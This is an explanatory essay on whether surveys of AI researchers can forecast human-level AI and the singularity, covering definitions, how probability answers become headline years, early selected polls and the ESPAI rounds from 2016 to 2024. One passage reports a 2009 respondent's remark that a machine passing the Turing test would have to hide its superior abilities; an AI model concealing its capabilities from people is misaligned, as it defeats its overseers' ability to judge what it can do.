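# Can expert surveys forecast artificial general intelligence and the singularity?

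## What the singularity is and what an expert survey asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. They argue that people do research by methods that can be learned and taught, and that once machines learn these methods, they can use them to improve their own design. Each improved machine can then do better research than the one before it.

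Since the 1970s, surveyors have asked AI researchers when machines will match people at every task, and sometimes whether runaway progress would follow. The public usually hears the answers as a single year, such as 2047. How useful that year is as a forecast depends on which event the respondents had in mind and what kind of statement they made about it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to overtake people, according to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The argument that most later writers use comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities,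 the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His definition guarantees that such a machine would be good at designing machines, but not that the next improvement would be as easy to find as the last, and much of the later dispute is about this second point.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is close to the form of a modern forecast, with a probability (above one half) and a deadline (the end of 2000). No one had built such a machine by then.

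The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, using the word "singularity" in conversation for the point at which accelerating technology would end human affairs as we know them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised its present sense, first in a 1983 magazine piece and again ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes both Ulam and Good, and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought the essential thing was the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, after which "our models must be discarded".

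Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He conceded that the singularity might never come if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most of his contemporaries estimated. His forecast also covers more than AI, because he counted large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as possible routes to superhuman intelligence.

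Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, brought the idea to a general audience in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), Kurzweil extended exponential trends in several technologies and predicted a singularity before the middle of the century. He expected human-level machine intelligence in about 2029 and the singularity, which he describes as a merging of human and machine intelligence, in about 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. Journalists often confuse the two predictions. For example, Jefferson Public Radio's *The Singularity Is Not Near—It’s Already Here* (2026) reports that Kurzweil predicted AI would surpass human intelligence in 2045, which is his date for the singularity rather than for human-level machine intelligence.

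### Four events and their separate dates

The same merging happens when journalists report survey results, and it does more damage there because the survey questions are more exact than the journalists' wording.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosest of the terms, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and there is no agreed test for it. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively arrived. By August he was dismissing talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Huang may be wrong about either, but the two views are compatible. Shivam explains that people in the field usually treat AGI, or human-level ability, as a milestone that could come before the singularity, when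 machines would improve themselves without limit.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter notion, and it is the event to which the 2047 forecast refers. The term comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among authors at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which respondents were told that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, "every task" includes wiring a house as well as writing a legal brief. A machine that does a job superbly but costs twice as much as a human worker does not count. Respondents were asked to leave aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about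 "feasibility, not adoption". An HLMI forecast is therefore about what machines could do, and employers might take many more years to use them. The forecast is also conditional, because respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war or a long legal ban on AI research to delay progress was supposed to leave that expectation out.

The same survey has a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents date FAOL and HLMI decades apart, even though the two look like nearly the same event because occupations consist largely of tasks. This gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single date.

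Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than any of these. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book on the subject, describes it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A machine that did every job slightly better and slightly more cheaply than human workers would meet the definition of HLMI but fall well short of superintelligence.

Unlike the other terms, which refer to what machines can do, "the singularity" refers to a period of change. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the usual order of events, in which people build human-level AI and a chain of events then leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The speed is a hypothesis, and someone can expect human-level AI without accepting it. Grace and colleagues therefore asked about an intelligence explosion in separate questions, which assumed that HLMI already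 existed.

A date for HLMI is not necessarily the earliest date for the singularity. The feedback loop requires machines that can do AI research, and these might exist while an electrician is still cheaper than a robot. In that case the explosion would begin before HLMI. Progress might also stay gradual after HLMI arrives, because each further improvement proves harder to find. One person could consistently expect AGI in 2030, HLMI in 2050, superintelligence in 2070 and no singularity.

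Press coverage in 2026 blurred these distinctions. In July Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that may be hard to control fully. The Week defined it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. In October, Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) described it as AI development outpacing human control. These definitions can give different answers about the same system. If a laboratory's system improved itself rapidly but staff could still control it, with difficulty, it would meet ABC's definition but not Report's. The cognitive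 scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, objected that none of the executives who made the claim had defined the term.

The same stories also cite survey figures. *„Чаках това през целия си живот“* ("I have waited for this my whole life"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, presents Altman's claim and the 2023 survey's 50% chance that AI will outperform people at every task by 2047 as evidence that experts remain divided on whether the singularity has come. But the survey's respondents were estimating when HLMI would arrive, and they could agree or disagree with Altman whatever date they gave.

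### How a belief about timing becomes a year

Even when the event is clearly defined, people's beliefs about when it will happen are vague. Vinge's "surprised" shows that he thought dates outside his window were unlikely, but not whether he meant one chance in five or one in fifty. Surveyors avoid this ambiguity by asking for probabilities.

An imaginary researcher fills in a questionnaire at the end of 2026. The surveyor asks her in how many years HLMI will be 10% likely to exist, then 50% likely, then 90% likely. She answers 5, 20 and 50 years, so she gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2031, a 50% chance by 2046 and a 90% chance by 2076.

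This belief can be drawn as a line on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The line starts at zero today, passes through 10% at 2031 and 50% at 2046, and reaches 90% at 2076. It never falls, because anything that has happened by 2046 has also happened by 2047. It need not ever reach 100%, since she may think there is some chance that HLMI never comes. Statisticians call this line a cumulative distribution. It gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. Her answers fix only three points on the line, so the surveyor has to choose a curve to fill in the rest.

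The median is the year at which the line crosses 50%, which here is 2046. She thinks HLMI is as likely to come after that year as before it.

This is a much weaker statement than "she expects it in 2046". Her probability rises 40 percentage points between 2031 and 2046, or about 2.7 points a year, and another 40 points between 2046 and 2076, or about 1.3 points a year. Unless the curve has a sharp step, she gives 2046 itself only a 2 or 3 percent chance. An average date would be no better as a summary, because if she allows even a small chance that HLMI never arrives, her average waiting time is infinite, while her median stays the same.

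The median also doesn't show how sure a person is. A colleague who answers 15, 20 and 25 years has the same median, 2046, but is much more certain about the timing. He gives HLMI less than a 10% chance of arriving in the next decade and thinks it very likely by 2051, while she gives it a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 10% chance of not having arrived after fifty. That difference matters to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare.

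Surveyors can also fix the years and ask for the probabilities. If our researcher is consistent, she will answer 50% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years, which produces the same graph, but real respondents are less consistent.

When a newspaper writes that experts expect human-level AI in a certain year, it is normally reporting a 50% point of this kind, taken from a curve that combines many people's answers. Grace and colleagues also use "expected date" for the year their combined forecast reaches 50%. Their date of 2047 means that, if science continues undisrupted, the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by then, and a 10% chance by 2027. This doesn't imply that half of the experts think HLMI will come by 2047, or that most of them would name a year close to it, because the curve averages the answers of people who disagree widely.

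The evidence on these surveys therefore has to answer two questions, what AI experts believe about timing and whether those beliefs predict when the event will happen. A survey's answer to the first depends on who replied, how the surveyors worded the question and how they combined the answers. Even a flawless survey could leave the second open, since people can hold a clear and widely shared belief about something they cannot foresee. The respondents surveyed by Grace and colleagues know the technology and have watched it develop, which is a reason to listen to them, but their expertise is in AI research rather than forecasting. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

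## Polls of small, selected groups of experts

Before 2016, people who polled experts on when to expect human-level AI mostly asked whatever group was close at hand, such as a conference audience. The polls were small, and the organisers rarely made strong claims based on them. But the results still circulate, and they clearly show how much the predicted date depends on who answers.

### A poll from 1972

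The AI researcher Donald Michie published the earliest known poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie based his article on a series of lectures in London that November, but he doesn't say that the respondents were the lecture audience, as some later writers have assumed. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

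Respondents seem to have chosen between 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years for the arrival of such a system. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results, in that order, as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent. These add up to only 62, and *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents, so the figures are almost certainly numbers of people. If so, the median answer was 50 years, which points to 2022.

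Grace notes that respondents to Michie's poll expected a longer wait than the thirty to forty years typical of later polls, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. The coarse answer options may explain some of the difference, since someone who had thirty-five years in mind might have picked fifty. Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

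### Polls at conferences

Several of the later polls that forecast a shorter wait for AGI came from one community, the minority of AI researchers who try to build general intelligence directly instead of working on specific problems. They hold conferences under the name AGI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney.

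The respondents estimated when an AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the years by which they thought it 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best guess as a 50% point and gives the median years for the Turing test as 2020 (10%), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). The median 50% years were 2030 for third-grade problem solving and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

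Even these 21 people didn't agree on the order of events. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that wants to pass as human must hide its superior abilities. Some asked which Turing test was meant, and the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. The respondents also thought that $100 billion a year in extra funding would bring the dates forward by only a few years. (Some of the forms said $1 billion, because of a typing error.)

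A poll at Dartmouth College three years earlier had very different results. It was taken at AI@50, an event marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 meeting that launched AI as a field, and the surviving participants of that meeting attended. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years, 50 said it would never happen, and 23 expected it within fifty years.

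*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) points out that most of the researchers at Dartmouth did not focus on AGI. That may explain much of the contrast between the two polls, but their questions also differed. Simulating "every other aspect" of intelligence is harder than holding a conversation, and some respondents may have taken it to include consciousness. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* also reports Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that many of the Dartmouth respondents were students rather than experts.

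*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled a more mixed audience at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. It drew 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other disciplines and business. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as something that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

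The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The middle half of the 50% answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought it would never happen. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of "an already self-selected group" and advised readers to treat the results very cautiously.

They also asked how likely the IBM computer Watson was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, a forecast they could check within weeks. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One event a month away doesn't test a forecast for 2050, but the other answers allowed even less of a check.

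### Four groups with the same questionnaire

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, asked four groups the same questions, which earlier pollsters had not done. This makes the groups' answers directly comparable.

- PT-AI consisted of participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
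- AGI consisted of participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence at Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and were committed to pursuing general intelligence.
- EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100 was a list of the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

The questionnaire defined a "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. The AI Impacts surveys later used the same name for a stricter event. Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid familiar terms, such as "singularity" or "artificial intelligence", that might associate the questionnaire with a particular camp, although its title included "artificial intelligence". They later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of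 profession or the professions most people work in.

Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They picked the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. The menu ran to the year 5000, and they could also tick "never". They also estimated how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI existing, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is close to what other writers call superintelligence. The table gives the median answers.

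| Group | Replies | HLMI 10% likely | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
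| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

People usually quote this survey's combined median of 2040, shown in the bottom row. The AGI group's median was also 2040, while the other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so it pulled the combined median towards its own. The unweighted average of the four group medians is 2047. The range in Müller and Bostrom's abstract, "around 2040-2050", is a fairer description.

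The combined figures for 90% probability also leave out some sceptics. At that level, 28 people, about a sixth of the total, chose "never", and Müller and Bostrom excluded them when calculating the median of 2075. Counting "never" as later than any listed year would have produced a later median.

The choice of group matters even more for the step from HLMI to superintelligence. The AGI group gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%. The combined figure of 75% seems to support Müller and Bostrom's summary that experts expect superintelligence within that time, but the most cited authors thought it only as likely as not. All four groups thought a jump within two years unlikely.

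### Emerj's question about the singularity

*When Will We Reach the Singularity?* reports a poll by Emerj, a company that publishes research on AI in business. Emerj interviewed 32 AI researchers with doctorates and asked when they expected the singularity to occur, if at all. It described the singularity to its readers as an event in which "computer intelligence would surpass and exceed that of human intelligence", with profound consequences for society.

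Emerj gives no date for the interviews. Its article discusses the published results of the 2016 AI Impacts survey and includes it among surveys from "the last four years", so the article probably appeared between 2017 and 2020. Emerj has also published its founder's account of his 2015 poll on a different event. He asked 33 AI researchers when machines would be self-aware in the way that animals are.

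In the singularity poll, 45% of respondents named a date before 2060, 34% named a later date, and 21% thought the singularity would probably never occur. These shares fit 29 answers, split 13, 10 and 6. They can't come from 32 answers, because 14 out of 32 is 44% and 15 out of 32 is 47%, so three of the researchers probably didn't answer this question. With so few answers, one person switching would change a share by more than three percentage points.

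The 21% is higher than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where only 4% of respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. The word "singularity" may have put some people off, or Emerj may have surveyed a more sceptical group, but six people are too few to tell which.

Emerj concluded that its respondents expected the singularity sooner than Müller and Bostrom's did, partly because it misread a cumulative distribution. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent was 90% sure that HLMI would arrive by 2075, but Emerj took this to mean that half the respondents were 90% sure it would arrive after that year. Emerj also equated HLMI with AGI when it discussed Müller and Bostrom, and with the singularity when it discussed the 2016 survey. Its description of the singularity requires machines to surpass people but doesn't mention runaway progress. The 45% is therefore weak evidence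 about when researchers expect an intelligence explosion.

### How selection moves a date

Researchers who think AGI is near have more reason than sceptics to work on it, attend a conference about it and fill in a questionnaire about it. Some sceptics therefore drop out of the sample at each step, even if the organisers treat everyone alike. AI Impacts considers the participants in the 2009 conference both expert and "highly selected for being optimistic". A second poll of the same community fits this pattern. Sixty of the more than 200 people registered for the 2011 AGI conference replied to an emailed questionnaire, and nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*.

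The best evidence is still Müller and Bostrom's table, because every group was asked the same question. The AGI group gave the earliest median years for both 50% and 90% probability, but the differences are modest, and in groups of 26 or 29 people a few different replies could shift a median by several years. At 10% probability, the Greek researchers gave the earliest median instead, and all four medians lie between 2020 and 2024.

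The AGI researchers may also have given earlier dates because they understood the problem better. Goertzel and colleagues defend their choice of respondents on roughly these grounds, arguing that predictions from the people most involved in working towards human-level AI deserve careful consideration, even though such judgments are highly uncertain. But the most cited authors had the stronger record of results in AI, and they were less confident. The survey can't show which group had the better judgment, but it does show that inviting different experts could have changed the year that headlines attributed to "experts".

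People who decline to answer are harder to study because their opinions are missing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Refusals like his may help explain why a group known for its critical views still gave a median of 2048.

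Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether the majority who hadn't responded shared Dreyfus's view that the exercise was a waste of time. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's median, while the one from PT-AI gave HLMI a 50% chance by a year 55 years later than the PT-AI median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confident judgment. The 25 who still hadn't replied are the people most likely to agree with Dreyfus.

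*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the possible overrepresentation of optimistic researchers as a limitation of expert surveys in general, not just small polls.

### What a selected group can still show

Even a badly skewed sample can support some conclusions. The median answer from 29 of the 100 most cited authors was 2050, so at least 15 or so of them gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by then, whatever the other 71 thought. This shows that some leading researchers in 2013 took the prospect seriously, but not that most of them did.

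A skewed sample can also be informative when the direction of the skew is known. If AGI conferences attract people who expect early success, the median for AI researchers as a whole was probably later than the AGI group's median of 2040. Disagreement within such a group also shows that its members have no consensus on the details despite their shared enthusiasm, as with the 21 people in 2009 who disagreed about the order of the milestones.

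Forecasts of the earliest date human-level AI might arrive seem to depend least on who was asked. AI Impacts compared four polls from 2009 to 2012 with its own 2016 survey and found that every median year for a 10% chance of human-level AI or something similar fell in the 2020s or 2030s. Respondents disagreed much more, sometimes by decades, about when AI would probably reach that level.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions, and they suggested repeating the questionnaire later to see how opinion changed. To learn what AI researchers in general believe, a surveyor needs a list of people chosen without regard to their interest in AGI. The TOP100 list was a small one of this kind, and in 2016 AI Impacts used a much longer list of researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences.

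## Surveys of authors at AI conferences

From 2016, the larger surveys of AI researchers drew their samples from publication records instead of conference audiences. The surveyors chose a few leading venues, listed everyone who had published there in a given year, and emailed every author whose address they could find.

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five conferences and in a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

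Researchers get onto such a list by having a paper on any topic in the field accepted by reviewers. The list therefore doesn't select for interest in AGI, which was the main worry about the earlier polls. Because the survey organizers know exactly whom they invited, they can calculate a response rate and look up the people who didn't respond. They can also repeat the survey a few years later with new authors from the same venues to see whether opinion has changed.

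A list of authors includes everyone who helped write a paper, from well-known professors to doctoral students on their first project, and the median respondent in 2016 had a career of only six years. It also leaves out people who don't publish at the chosen venues. The "AI experts" in headlines about these surveys are people who recently had a paper at a handful of academic venues.

### The 2016 survey

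*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known survey of this kind. The respondents had published at the 2015 meetings of two machine-learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then called NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They completed the questionnaire between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2018, so the same survey can be dated to any year from 2015 to 2018. The paper gives its forecasts as a number of years from the survey, so counting from the journal version makes them two years late.

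Of the 1,634 authors contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

This is at least a decade later than the "2040-2050" in Müller and Bostrom's abstract. A better sample, with fewer AGI enthusiasts, may partly explain the difference, but Müller and Bostrom had also used the name HLMI for an easier event. Grace and colleagues point out that an easier event should, other things being equal, get an earlier date. Because the sample and the definition changed together, we can't tell from the two results how much of the difference came from each.

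### Similar dates from other surveys

Authors at two machine-learning conferences may not be representative of AI researchers as a whole. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared their result with a 2017 survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, *Expert and Non-expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Walsh asked non-experts and a broad range of AI and robotics experts an almost identical question about HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. The comparable figure for the conference authors was 2057, apparently the median of their individual answers rather than a point on the combined curve.

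The roboticists' answer is more informative because HLMI covers physical work, and people who build robots know how hard it is to get a machine to handle ordinary objects. If the conference authors had overlooked that difficulty, the roboticists should have given a much later date for HLMI, but their date was only four years after that of the other AI experts.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a late 2019 survey of authors at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. The researchers contacted 2,652 people, and 524 (20%) responded. But 214 of them didn't answer the forecasting questions, and 14 more gave unusable answers. That left 296 people, about 11% of those invited.

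Zhang and colleagues asked these new respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The same calculation gave 2058 for the 2016 answers, and the difference between the two sets of forecasts was not statistically significant.

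The 2019 event was easier because it leaves out up to a tenth of tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than workers, so the similar forecasts don't necessarily mean that opinion was stable. Either researchers had become slightly more cautious since 2016, or many of them answered a general question about human-level AI and paid little attention to the exact definition.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the 352 people who had answered in 2016 about HLMI again, using the original definition. They could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys, and this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Because these were the same people, a change in who replied can't explain the shift. But with so few people it was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had grown more pessimistic. It gives no sign that three more years of progress had led them to expect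 HLMI sooner.

### The four ESPAI rounds

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 with nearly the same questionnaire and has published two more rounds since. In 2023 it added four venues that cover a wider range of AI specialties: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

| Year asked | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI 50% likely by |
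|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (May–June) | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 (June–August) | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 (October) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 (December) | The same six | 1,580 | 10% | 2042, according to Portfolio |

AI Impacts keeps its questionnaire short by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents, so not everyone counted in the fourth column contributed to the date in the last column. The 2023 HLMI forecast is based on answers from 1,714 people.

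AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date comes from a Hungarian news report on that publication, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). Portfolio's figures for 2016 and 2023 match the published papers, but it gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues describe that forecast as both "2060" and 37 years away. The 2042 figure could be off by a year for the same reason.

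According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in 2024 and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents. The 10% response rate includes the people it removed, so it is hard to say what share of the intended authors took part. The 2023 round was larger, although AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

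The six venues also cover less of the field than they once did. Portfolio reports that researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because these companies now publish less at those venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a full sample of the field would have given a date earlier than 2042.

### Six still years and a fall of thirteen

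Between 2016 and 2022, AI systems beat the best human players at Go and learned to write fluent text, yet the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year. It then moved by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, and reportedly another five years by December 2024.

A stable forecast date can mean that progress roughly matched expectations. Someone who thought in 2016 that HLMI was 45 years away, and then saw about as much progress as she had expected, should have thought in 2022 that it was 39 years away, which is close to the 37 years respondents gave. If researchers had simply kept saying that HLMI was about 45 years away, the forecast date would have moved to 2067.

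The forecasts looked stable partly because people usually quote the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance. That year stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, but the year for a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029. Forecasts for particular tasks also changed a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that the date for an AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, which they thought might reflect new methods in language processing. Respondents evidently took account of news about AI, but for several years the news that changed their forecasts for individual tasks did not change their date for all tasks together.

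The fall in 2023 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, and found that a difference of that size would occur about once in ten thousand surveys if opinion had not changed. The new venues don't explain the fall either. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in 2022, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

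The obvious explanation for the earlier dates is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, between the two rounds. Grace and colleagues mention it among the events of that year, along with two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI and the first moves by governments to regulate it. Comparing the two rounds can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the attention it received. Researchers read the news and talk to each other, and after a year in which famous colleagues had warned publicly about AI surpassing people, they may have found an early date more reasonable, or only less embarrassing to report.

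Two other results suggest that new technical evidence does not fully explain the change in the HLMI forecast. Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share choosing the second half rose only slightly, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, and had been 67% in 2016. Forecasts for narrower tasks also moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later.

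The larger shift is defensible. After using a chatbot that could attempt almost anything, a researcher might reasonably decide that one general method would carry over to many jobs, and this would change her forecast for "every task" more than her forecast for folding laundry. But the HLMI date may also move easily because forecasters have little to check a guess about 2047 or 2060 against, whereas for a task a few years away they can think about specific systems and what those systems still get wrong.

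Whichever explanation is right, anyone who used the 2022 survey to plan for HLMI around 2060 had an outdated figure little more than a year later. The 2023 respondents had new information and may well have been closer to the truth. The confidence interval around each survey's curve measures only how well the sample represents the average view of people like the respondents, not whether that view might soon shift by more than a decade.

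### Where respondents studied

Disagreement within one round can be larger than the change between rounds. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046), while those who took it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years (by 2090). The gap was wider still between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

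Grace and colleagues used where respondents earned their first degree as a proxy for country of origin. Many of the Asian-educated respondents were studying or working outside Asia when they answered, so the gap is not simply a difference between Chinese and American laboratories. Differences in standing don't seem to explain it either, because neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

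The gap was much smaller for nearer events. Both groups expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in ten to eleven years, but for a surgeon's job, the median estimate was 31 years among respondents educated in Asia and 41 years among those educated in North America.

Grace and colleagues also found a significant difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia gave waiting times 49% shorter than the North Americans' when the analysis included only demographic characteristics. When it also included features of the survey, only how they framed the question remained a significant predictor.

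The surveys measured this gap but were not designed to explain it. The two groups may have understood "every task" differently, or they may have grown up with different ideas about technology. Differences in technical knowledge are a less likely cause, because the respondents had published at the same conferences. The headline date of 2061 fell 15 years after one large group's forecast and 29 years before the other's, so it did not reflect a consensus. It would have been different if the conferences had attracted a different mix of people.

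### The people who didn't reply

In every ESPAI round, at least 79% of invitees did not take part. If their opinions differ from the participants', the results suffer from non-response bias. A commenter with the username lilly made this criticism under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round. The commenter argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about risks from AI, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey but would have answered it differently.

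Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She mainly defended the survey's findings on human extinction, so her arguments need separate checking for the HLMI dates.

Grace first says that most people could not have known what they were accepting or refusing, because the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. This is a good defence of the answers about extinction but a weaker defence of the predicted dates, since that description tells the reader that the survey is about forecasting. A researcher who, like Hubert Dreyfus, thinks such forecasts are worthless could still have deleted the email for that reason. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents seemed to have declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts that the true share is that high.

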